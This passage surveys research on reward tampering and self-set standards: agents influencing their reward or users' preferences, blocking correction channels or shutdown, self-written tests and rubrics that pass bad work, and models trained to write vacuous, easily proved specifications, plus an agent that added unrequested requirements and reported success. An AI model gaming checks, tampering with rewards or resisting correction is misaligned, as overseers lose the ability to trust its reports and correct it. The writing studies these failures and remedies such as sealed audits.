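Even when the assumptions hold, the remedy protects a bad reward function as well as a good one. A coding agent whose original test checked only that an answer was not negative would leave the test alone and keep passing it with wrong answers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. The remedy also does not address tampering with the function's input, as when an agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera.

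*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then uses the agent's current estimates of what is valuable to predict how much reward each copy would earn. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. In four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent that learned from the true reward.

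Much of that success seems to come from the data the agent had at the start. Opryshko and colleagues first gave it experience without tampering. In the task where they varied the amount of this data, an agent with none did no better than ordinary training. In five of the seven tasks, a reward model fitted to the clean data and then frozen did as well as the true reward, even without the comparison of copies. They warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. They also tried comparing the agent before and after each training step, but this did not reliably prevent tampering. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its estimates had already shifted to approve of the new behaviour.

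### When the standard is what a person wants

An agent with no access to the reward function may still be able to change the person whose wishes that function represents, which is the strongest form of influence channel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, the first conspiracy theory lowers its total by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third step onwards.

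An obvious fix, which Carroll and colleagues compare to Everitt's approach, is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. This works if Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will draw him back if he loses interest. The system can also still have a reason to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

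Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that all of a person's possible selves consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out any action. These are toy examples with known preferences, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

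Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some of the incentive to shape the standard. Under the method in *MONA* (2025), the agent optimises one step at a time and relies on a person's approval of each action to account for later consequences. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a trick that would raise its reward several steps later, but it can still gain by making the person think well of its present action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tries to remove that gain by asking for approval of an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. An action that tampers with the approval then doesn't tend to raise its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. This fails if an action can raise its own rating in particular, and it assumes that the person's approval was accurate before any tampering.

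### Correcting an agent while it runs

People make mistakes when they specify what they want, so they need to be able to correct an agent that is already running. But Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Their ideal of an unriggable process therefore seems to require people to give up the ability to make these corrections.

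Suppose an overseer has given an agent the reward function B by mistake, and there is an 80% chance that she will notice and replace it with D. The agent can block the channel she would use to make the change. If it leaves the channel open, the expected reward function is 0.2B + 0.8D. If it blocks the channel, the function stays at B. The process is riggable because the agent's policy changes the expected reward function. With the career example's rewards of 10 for B and 1 for D, the agent expects a reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 if it leaves the channel open and 10 if it blocks it.

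Removing the channel would be a poor solution, because it would leave the agent with B for good. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their ideal requires people to rigorously settle a great deal in advance, and they ask whether "almost unriggable" processes might be easier to modify. But whether an agent has a reason to rig a process also depends on how it plans. An agent that plans as though it would keep B forever expects 10 whether the channel is open or blocked, so it gains nothing by blocking the channel, and the overseer can still correct it. However, the agent doesn't prepare for corrections, so it may spend hours moving rocks that it later has to move back. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from an accidental change.

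Agents with uninfluenceable learning prepare for corrections but may ignore some of them. For example, a counterfactual agent can disregard a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace that process without the agent resisting.

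In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the agent accepts corrections. The agent is first given the option to refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent corrections in ways that carry one. Its reward for each action is then the total it would expect to earn if it took that action and refused corrections, whether or not it actually refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. If Q(s, a₀) is the value of taking action a in state s while refusing, the agent gets Q(s, a₀) for refusing and Q(s, a₀) + δ for accepting. It considers only this immediate reward, so the possibility that it may later lose the goal by accepting does not affect its choice.

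In Hudson's example, an agent's direct path to a target crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request. A button on a detour disables such requests. Under the original goal, the agent does best by taking the direct path and refusing to shut down. If it can't refuse, it takes the detour and presses the button. Under the modified goal, the detour only wastes time and accepting a shutdown request earns the bonus, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

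Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the modified goal does not reduce performance before a correction arrives. One condition is that the original goal must not value its own survival. The experiments so far cover gridworlds and language models given the modified goal in a prompt. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage ways of blocking a correction that leave the agent no worse off, so people have to build the correction channel so that disrupting it always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

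## Systems that write their own tests and scoring guides

Many agents write their own tests without any reward for making them easy. A language model edits a program and its tests, then keeps the new version if the tests look good. Developers leave the tests to the agent because people can't write new ones after every edit. Guo and colleagues, who stated the limit on gates discussed earlier, also ran experiments to see how well this works.

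The researchers' agents wrote programs that play Atari video games. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of self-written tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the current program, its tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1, typically the share of tests the program passed. To measure real performance, the researchers ran the final program through 30 hidden games and never showed the agent the result.

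Seven models each worked on five games, which gave 35 model-game pairs. With no other check in place, every pair ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of the final programs did worse than random play. GPT-5.5, for example, ended with a perfect self-score of 1.00 on Seaquest, but its program scored 0 points, against 68.4 for random play.

The figure of 15 makes the failures look a little worse than they were. Six were Pong programs that lost every point and finished at −21, only slightly below the random-play average of −20.7, and four of the other nine came from one model, Qwen3.6-Plus. The self-scores are stronger evidence because they did not separate the better programs from the worse ones. Only Gemini-3-Flash's program beat random play at Pong, with −16.2, but its self-score of 0.90 was lower than those of five of the six programs that lost every point.

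Some agents never found a good program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Nearly all of the agent's own tests passed throughout the run.

### The sealed audit

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose the sealed audit mentioned earlier. The agent goes on writing tests and using them to find bugs, but they no longer decide which version to keep. Each round works as follows:

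1. The agent submits a candidate program and candidate tests. The system rejects them at once if they fail basic validity checks.
2. The system runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, but does not use it in the decision.
3. The system plays both the current program and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games. Call their average scores b and c.
4. It computes a slack δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min and ρ are constants that the researchers set in advance.
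5. If c ≥ b − δ, the candidate program and its tests replace the current ones. Otherwise the system keeps the current program and tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted or rejected its candidate.

The agent can't pick easy audit games because the system fixes them, and it can't tailor a program to them because they are hidden. The audit returns only a single accept or reject, which keeps the agent from optimizing for the audit score. The audit games are separate from the 30 games used to measure final performance.

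The slack lets through candidates that are slightly worse, which is sensible because game scores are noisy. But each candidate is compared only with the current program, not the best one so far. Suppose the slack were 10%. A program that scores 20 could be replaced by one that scores 18, and then by one that scores 16.2. After ten such steps the score would be about 7, even though every step passed the audit.

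Nothing like this happened in the longer run that Guo and colleagues describe, in which the audit accepted two early candidates and rejected the next 19. However, the audit ranked the two accepted programs in the wrong order. The second scored higher than the first on the audit, 14.2 against 12.7, but its real performance was lower, 13.8 against 17.6. This can happen because even a sealed audit uses only a sample of games.

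### Six conditions on Breakout

The fullest comparison uses Breakout, where a human player scores about 30. Besides no protection and the sealed audit, the researchers tried four conditions. The first let the agent change its tests only to make them stricter. The second required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline in a check the agent wrote. The third, a "self-test gate", used the agent's own tests to accept or reject each candidate, and restored the earlier program and tests after a rejection. The fourth used the sealed audit but showed the agent the audit scores.

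The table gives the average real score over three runs. The figure after ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
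| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | over time limit | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

Forbidding weaker tests left four of the six models with lower average scores than no protection. The rule only detects visible weakening. An agent could make the suite stricter by adding twenty tests in which the ball falls straight down, but a program that misses every ball coming in at an angle would still pass all twenty. Requiring a program to beat a trivial baseline has a similar weakness, because a program can become much worse than its predecessor and still beat the baseline. Neither rule compares the candidate with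 the current program, and an agent needs that comparison to avoid getting worse.

Showing the agent the audit scores lowered the average for five of the six models and raised it for none. The drop was large for Doubao and GPT-5.5 and small for Gemini. Even with the scores visible, every model except Doubao did better with the audit than with no protection. Hiding the scores seems to help, but these results don't show that an audit becomes useless once the agent can see them.

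### How much of the gain comes from the audit

Three runs per condition are few, and some of the ranges are very wide. With three runs, the worst one lies between two-thirds and four-thirds of the ± figure below the average, so the sealed-audit and unprotected runs overlapped for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Doubao. They did not overlap for Gemini, and the published figures are not precise enough to tell for Kimi and GPT-5.5. Still, the results favoured the audit for all six models. If the audit made no difference and each model were equally likely to come out either way, that would happen only 1 time in 64.

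The conditions in the table also did not all give the agent the same number of attempts, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on Breakout with four models and equal numbers of candidates. The average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The self-test gate achieved about 80% of the audit's gain without any outside evidence. The agents found programs of similar quality during the search in all three conditions, but without protection they lost 6.9 points on average between their best program and their last. The self-test gate cut that loss to 0.5 and the audit to 0.4.

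This weakens the claim that an outside signal is necessary. On these figures, most of the benefit came from rejecting some changes and restoring the earlier version, and the agent's own tests were good enough to trigger that. But the comparison includes no ranges, and it disagrees with the larger table. With the self-test gate, GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 in this comparison and 7.2 in the larger table, while DeepSeek scored 16.4 and 6.8. Such large differences between two tests of the same condition make the audit's 1.5-point advantage hard to interpret.

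The hidden games also behaved differently from the games the agent knew. Some, for example, could repeat the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Part of the gap between self-score and performance is therefore *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of testing and use. An outside tester who knew only the ordinary game might also have been too optimistic. None of the six conditions had someone else write the tests from the same information, so the study can't separate the effect of who wrote the tests from the effect of what the writer knew.

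The shift doesn't explain everything. The DeepSeek program fell from 17.6 to 7.5 while the rules of the hidden games stayed the same and nearly all its tests passed, so the agent must have damaged the program without noticing. But the shift may make the audit look more effective than it was. If the audit games behaved like the hidden games, the audit supplied information about the conditions of use that no self-written test could have contained.

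On three other games, the audit improved the average in nine of twelve comparisons, left two unchanged and lowered one slightly. The two unchanged cases were Pong programs that lost every point with or without the audit, so the agent had no good version to keep.

### Self-written tests in ordinary programming

Most coding agents are told what the program should do, so their task is easier than that of an Atari agent, which has to discover what works by trial and error. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 open-source applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. They then ran each suite on faulty copies of its application, 74 on average, each of which broke a single requirement.

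The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models caught less than 40%. The agents had mostly understood the specifications. Of the tests that Opus wrote, 96.1% passed on the correct application, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8% of the reference tests. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program hardly helped, raising the share of faults that its tests caught from 37.7% to 38.1%.

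The tests were often correct but too easy. One faulty copy produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus had written a test for this feature, but it checked only that the script was long and contained some command names, so the faulty copy passed. Many suites were also small and left out combinations of inputs. Sol tested a search command with only one file, so it missed a fault that made the command ignore a second file.

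Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of programs are good, and that each of the others contains one fault of this kind. If good programs always pass, passing Opus's suite should raise an overseer's confidence from 70% to about 84%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.445, or about 2.2, while the FeatureArc results give roughly 1.1. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but we should expect a gap in this direction because Egashira and colleagues planted their faults in a correct program, whereas an agent's own faults tend to come from the same misreadings as its tests.

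Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so 55.5% is not an estimate of how many real bugs Opus would catch. The specifications were also unusually complete. On 30 applications, Sol caught 25.5% of the faults when it worked from these specifications and 4.0% when it worked from the developers' own documentation.

A test writer evidently needs to know what the program should do. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured how much this matters in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. They wrote short descriptions of eight small programming tasks that left out some of the required behaviour, as real requests often do. Models wrote 48 programs from these descriptions, and 30 of the programs had bugs. A second model call then wrote tests without seeing the code. When it had only the description and an instruction to probe unusual and invalid inputs, its tests caught 18 of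 the 30 buggy programs. They caught all 30 when it had the full specification as a list of rules, and 27 when it had the same content in one paragraph. A test writer that planned its coverage first but had no specification caught two.

Tests written without that knowledge can also make a program worse. In a later task, programs had to print durations and, by an unstated rule, leave out zero values, so one hour should print as "1h". The tests based only on the description required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match. None of the programs ended up correct with these tests, whereas all of them did when the tests came from the specification.

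Haeri and Ghelichi also built a system that repairs code and tests together. It produced correct programs 72% of the time, compared with 50% for untested code and 100% for code whose tests came from the specification. They write that joint repair can change a correct test to match buggy code. They do not report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall it explains. The tasks also favour their method, since the researchers chose descriptions with gaps and wrote the rules that filled them. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes, so testing could not improve the results.

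Sometimes an agent's tests are too strict about the wrong things. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a series of small tasks, with and without a one-page file of general rules. One rule required an idempotency key, a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, for any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, extended this requirement to operations that the task had not mentioned. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, but the program failed more than half of the hidden tests.

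The report that the agent's own tests passed was true. The hidden tests failed because they never sent the extra key. The agent had some basis for requiring the key, because the file told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, and Dhuri calls the agent's reading defensible. But the file also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the other three agents followed that instruction instead. The 11 steps come from only four sets of tasks, in which later steps inherited the first mistake, so they don't show how often this would happen.

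### Scoring guides written by the model in training

Developers can't grade an essay or a piece of advice by simply running a test on a computer, so they often use a *scoring guide*, or rubric, which lists the criteria a good answer should meet. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and developers use the result as a reward in training. Since each question needs its own guide, developers increasingly have a model write the guides.

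These guides have the same weakness as self-written tests. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a model-written guide checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does this but adds a false statement still receives the full reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to pad their answers to meet criteria such as "completeness". A model in training can exploit such gaps even if a different model wrote the guide.

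Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, went further and trained a model on guides that it wrote itself. For each request, the model first writes a guide and then an answer. Its reward is

R = 0.3 R_gold + 0.5 R_self + 0.2 R_format.

R_gold is the weighted share of criteria in an existing dataset's guide that the answer meets. R_self is the same share for the model's own guide. The researchers recognised that a model could raise R_self by writing a few trivial criteria, so R_format rewards guides of a normal length. R_format equals max(0, 1 − |n − 10|/5) for a guide with n criteria. It is highest at ten criteria and falls to zero at five and fifteen.

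The researchers also trained versions of the model that used only one of the two guides. They scored the answers on three public instruction-following benchmarks. They tested the guides by giving them to a separate judge model and recording how often it picked the best of several answers.

| Training | Quality of answers | Quality of guides |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.22 | 71.74 |
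| Dataset guide only | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| Own guide only | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both guides | 57.88 | 73.63 |

The model's answers improved as much when it trained only on its own guides as when it trained on the dataset's guides. This shows that a model can learn from a standard it sets itself. One plausible reason is that the model already knew many of the right criteria and learned to follow them more consistently. But its guides got worse overall during this training. They declined in factual accuracy, focus and safety, improved in mathematics, and barely changed for precise instructions. An overseer who watched only R_self would have missed the decline, because that score measures how well the answer fits the guide, not whether the guide is good.

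The model set only part of the standard. A separately trained judge model decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the researchers fixed the permitted length of the guides. They had also prepared the model with 5,000 examples from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so its first guides imitated that model's. Training took only about 90 steps, which may be too few for the decline in the guides to damage the answers. The limit on length doesn't make the criteria harder to meet, since ten trivial criteria earn the full format reward.

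Guides that change during training do not always get worse. In EvoLM, a system mentioned in the survey, the guides went from vague to specific during training. A more specific criterion is easier to apply consistently, but it can still be the wrong one.

### Models that set their own tasks

In *self-play*, a model sets the tasks that it then learns to solve. If it earned rewards only for solving them, it would do best to set trivial ones. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, avoids this by rewarding the role of task setter separately. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts at a task, the setter earns 1 − s, but it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

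Many of the tasks in Absolute Zero pair a short program with a question about it, such as what it will output for a given input. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the right answer, so the model chooses its own tasks but can't make a wrong answer count as right. This outside check is strong, but it covers only tasks that a computer can run and doesn't show whether they are worth learning.

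Other designs keep a weaker check. In R-Zero, the solver answers each question several times and its most common answer counts as correct. This filters out random slips but not consistent errors. A model that always counted dates instead of nights in hotel bookings would give the same wrong answer every time, and training would reinforce the mistake. In SPICE, the setter draws its questions from existing documents that the solver can't see. The answers then depend on text that the model didn't write, though the setter may still misread it.

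### Evaluators that change with the agent

A fixed outside standard has its own drawbacks. Agents eventually pass every test in a fixed set, and the set then no longer separates better versions from worse ones. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no test at all. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that evaluation should improve along with the agents. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

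The system searches through many versions of a body of code that contains the agents that do the work and the evaluators that judge it. Another agent edits this code to produce new versions. In each stage of the search, one evaluator stays unchanged and grades all the work while the system tries possible replacements. The system scores every evaluator on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the anchor. The system then erases every grade that depended on the old evaluator, because grades from two standards are not comparable.

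The anchor limits how much worse an evaluator can become. Let Q(e) be the true score of evaluator e on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of such a score is within η of the truth. The new evaluator's estimate is at least as high as the old one's. Its true score can be lower than its estimate by at most η, and the old evaluator's true score can be higher than its estimate by at most η. Therefore

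Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement can lose at most 6 points. Without an anchor, the loss would have no such limit, and the system might choose whichever evaluator gave its agents the highest grades.

These evaluators are not self-set standards under the definition used here, even when one writes its own scoring guide, as the evaluator of mathematical proofs does. The system drafts the standard, but whether it is adopted depends on a fixed procedure and a set of human or factual judgments. The editing agent sees results only from training cases, which are kept separate from the cases used to select the winning evaluator. This resembles the sealed audit of Guo and colleagues, except that the outside check applies to the evaluator rather than directly to the work.

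Where real tests existed, the approach produced better programs. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the best coding agent passed 82.1% of tasks not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search without a changing evaluator. On an easier programming benchmark, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%. The evaluator supplemented the benchmark's own tests. It also needed the anchor, because only the best of the code reviewers that Iacob and colleagues compared rejected most of the failing programs. Each comparison used one search per method, so chance may account for part of the difference.

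The results for proofs are less clear. Three graders gave the system's proofs an average of 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for an existing hand-designed system, with a standard error of about 0.4 on each figure. One of the three was the system's own grader, and without it the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The system also earned full marks on fewer proofs, 48.3% against 55.0%.

For scientific papers, the share that a panel of four language-model reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The system had produced one of those reviewers itself, but without that reviewer the share still rose from about 26% to 44%. The larger problem is that the anchor consists of human-written papers, while the evaluator judges machine-written papers during the search, so it can do well on the anchor and still judge the machine-written papers badly. The best reviewer from the ordinary search accepted machine-written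 papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted human and machine-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But it was stricter in general, accepting 32% of the human papers from a set in which people had accepted half. The method also treats every one of the earlier acceptances as a mistake, though no human reviewer read any of the machine-written papers. For the same reason, the higher acceptance rate of those papers shows only that language-model reviewers rated them higher.

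## Specifications written by the system whose code is proved

A test checks a program only on the inputs somebody thought to try. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program meets a formal specification on every input. The specification's two main parts are a *precondition*, which states what must be true of the input, and a *postcondition*, which states what must be true of the output. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, a good precondition is that the list is not empty. A good postcondition is that the result is in the list and nothing in the list is larger.

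In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the programmer writes both parts next to the code. A checker turns the code and the specification into logical formulas, which an automatic prover then tries to prove. If it succeeds, the postcondition holds for the output p(x) of program p on every input x that satisfies the precondition:

for all x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x)).

This is a much stronger guarantee than a passed test, but it is only as good as Pre and Post. A function that should return the largest number in a list but always returns 0 can be proved to meet the postcondition from the first example, "the result is not negative". The proof would fail for a correct function, which returns −3 for the list [−3]. An agent that wrote both the wrong function and this postcondition could truthfully report that the function was verified.

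A *vacuous specification* is one so weak that wrong programs satisfy it. Weakening the postcondition, as here, makes a specification accept more programs. Strengthening the precondition does too, because the program then has fewer inputs to handle. If the precondition allows only lists with one item, a function that always returns the first item passes. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it and every program passes.

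### Three levels of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three meanings of "verified". At the first level, the checker accepts the program. A function with no postcondition can reach this level. The checker proves that the function finishes and never reads outside the list, but it proves nothing about which number the function returns. The function that returns 0 therefore passes, even if a separate specification file contains a precise but unused definition of "largest".

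At the second level, the proof must pass a quick automatic check that the researchers wrote and call a gate. The gate requires at least one postcondition to name a definition from that file. It rejects the function above, but the function passes again if the file defines "largest" as "not negative" and a postcondition names that definition.

The third level is that the specification captures what the person wanted. This cannot be determined from the text of the program and its specification, because neither contains the person's intention.

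To see how far apart the levels are, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. The model writes a program in Dafny, and once the checker accepts it, a compiler translates it into Python. The table gives the results on three sets of short programming problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
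| Of those, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those, with a postcondition that names a separate definition | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The figures are probably low largely because of the prompt, whose worked example had no postcondition. The example instead listed expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and tests only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the method. They did not test whether a different prompt would close the gap.

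Failing the gate also doesn't prove that a specification is empty. For a function that doubles a number, "the result equals 2x" is an exact specification, but it fails if the programmer writes it out directly instead of using a named definition. A named definition that is true of every output passes, even though it rules nothing out.

On HumanEval, 1,519 of the 1,640 attempts passed the benchmark's standard tests, so most of the programs were correct. But the checker accepted at least 106 of the 121 attempts that did not pass, so acceptance did little to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. If passing the tests counts as good, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is at most about 1.14. That is about as weak as the FeatureArc figure for agents' own tests, although the word "verified" might lead an overseer to expect much stronger evidence.

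The researchers' own system enforces the second level. Several agents, all running on the same model, write the specification, the program and the proof, and the system rejects any component that fails the gate. In an internal audit before they added the gate, the researchers estimated that it would have rejected about 27% of the components the checker had accepted, though they say this estimate still needs validating against the original records.

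With the gate in place, the system produced 1,080 fully verified programs for a set of basic problems in Rust, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a set of competition problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. These failures could have come from weak specifications, or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the software that ran the tests or the benchmark's own answers. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

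Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification when the program is correct. On the competition problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) passed stricter checks of their preconditions and postconditions.

### How well models write specifications

*Autoformalisation* is the translation of an ordinary request into a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task with 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agents wrote preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a checker for Rust programs, with a budget of $2.50 and a limit of 75 minutes per problem. A specification counted as correct only if, on a hidden set of cases, it accepted every valid input and correct output and rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

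Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Some of the failures in these figures make a correct program harder to verify but would not let a wrong one through. These are postconditions that reject correct outputs and preconditions that admit invalid inputs. The danger to an overseer comes from postconditions that accept wrong outputs and preconditions that exclude valid inputs.

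One of the problems is to split a range of whole numbers into pairs whose two numbers share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the range from 3 to 6, this accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. Every correct answer meets the condition, so no test with a correct answer could have exposed the mistake. Of the model's specifications, 76.6% passed all the cases with valid inputs and correct outputs, but only 57.8% passed once invalid inputs and wrong outputs were included.

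GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Agarwal and colleagues found 187 such problems on which they could fairly test its Python code, and it solved 153. When asked to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications that compiled, the model passed 49. Over three runs, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. An overseer could use this inconsistency by asking for several independent specifications and investigating any disagreement, but would miss a misreading common to all of them.

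### When training rewards a successful proof

Unlike that experiment, *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward for making their specifications easy to satisfy. The models received finished Dafny programs and had to add specifications to them. In one version of the training, they earned reward for correct syntax and for specifications that the checker could prove.

The researchers compared the results with a reference specification for each program. The table covers their largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

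| Training | Accepted by the checker | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for acceptance and for matching the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance raised the acceptance rate by almost 30 points but the share of strong specifications by only 3 points. Among accepted specifications, the share as strong as the reference fell from about 54% to 40%. The models had learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove. Some of the postconditions were unrelated to the program, such as the claim that 11 is greater than 10.

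Other specifications were relevant but nearly useless. One program searches a square grid for a princess and returns her position. The reference specification requires the returned square to contain her. The model rewarded for acceptance wrote a specification that required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid, so a program that always returned the top-left corner would have met it.

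Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a smaller model that they had trained with the reference comparison. They classed 60 specifications (52.2%) as too weak and 51 as unprovable. Only four were trivial, such as the postcondition "true". They conclude that the model failed mainly because it struggled to write strong specifications, not because it cheated. That seems right for this model, but its training had already penalised trivial specifications, so the count is weak evidence about models trained without the comparison. The figure of 60 may also be too high, because it includes cases where the comparison failed for technical reasons.

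The programs in this study already existed, so a weak specification did not hide the model's own coding errors. A model that wrote both the code and the specification would have more freedom, since it could change whichever was easier.

### Weak specifications from someone else

*Vericoding* is the task of writing a program and a proof for an existing specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 such specifications, some written by people and others translated by language models. The benchmark's software prevents the model under test from altering the specification. It also rejects known tricks for bypassing the proof, such as adding a false assumption.

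Models still produced trivial programs when the specification was weak enough to allow them. The researchers inspected a random sample of successful solutions and judged that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. A model that gives a trivial solution to one of these exploits a bad standard that it didn't write, as did the agents that faced a fixed test suite in *Building to the Test*. Bursuc and colleagues hold whoever writes the specifications responsible.

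### Running the postcondition on wrong outputs

The most direct way to find a weak postcondition is to test it on answers it should reject. A tool first compiles the postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The tester then supplies inputs paired with correct and incorrect outputs. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition should accept 7 and reject 0. "The result is not negative" accepts both, so the test shows that it is too weak.

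The choice of wrong outputs matters. The postcondition "the result is in the list" rejects 0 but accepts 3 and 5. Agarwal and colleagues had an unusually good supply of wrong outputs, because Codeforces lets contestants submit inputs designed to break each other's programs. When a program breaks, its output is a known wrong answer. Their benchmark averages 55 cases per problem in which the postcondition should reject an output.

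The researchers calculated that a few dozen cases of each kind would have caught most of the faulty specifications that the full set caught. The calculation leaves out faults that the full set missed, and the researchers accept that no finite set rules out every error. Some postconditions can't be run at all, such as those about infinitely many numbers.

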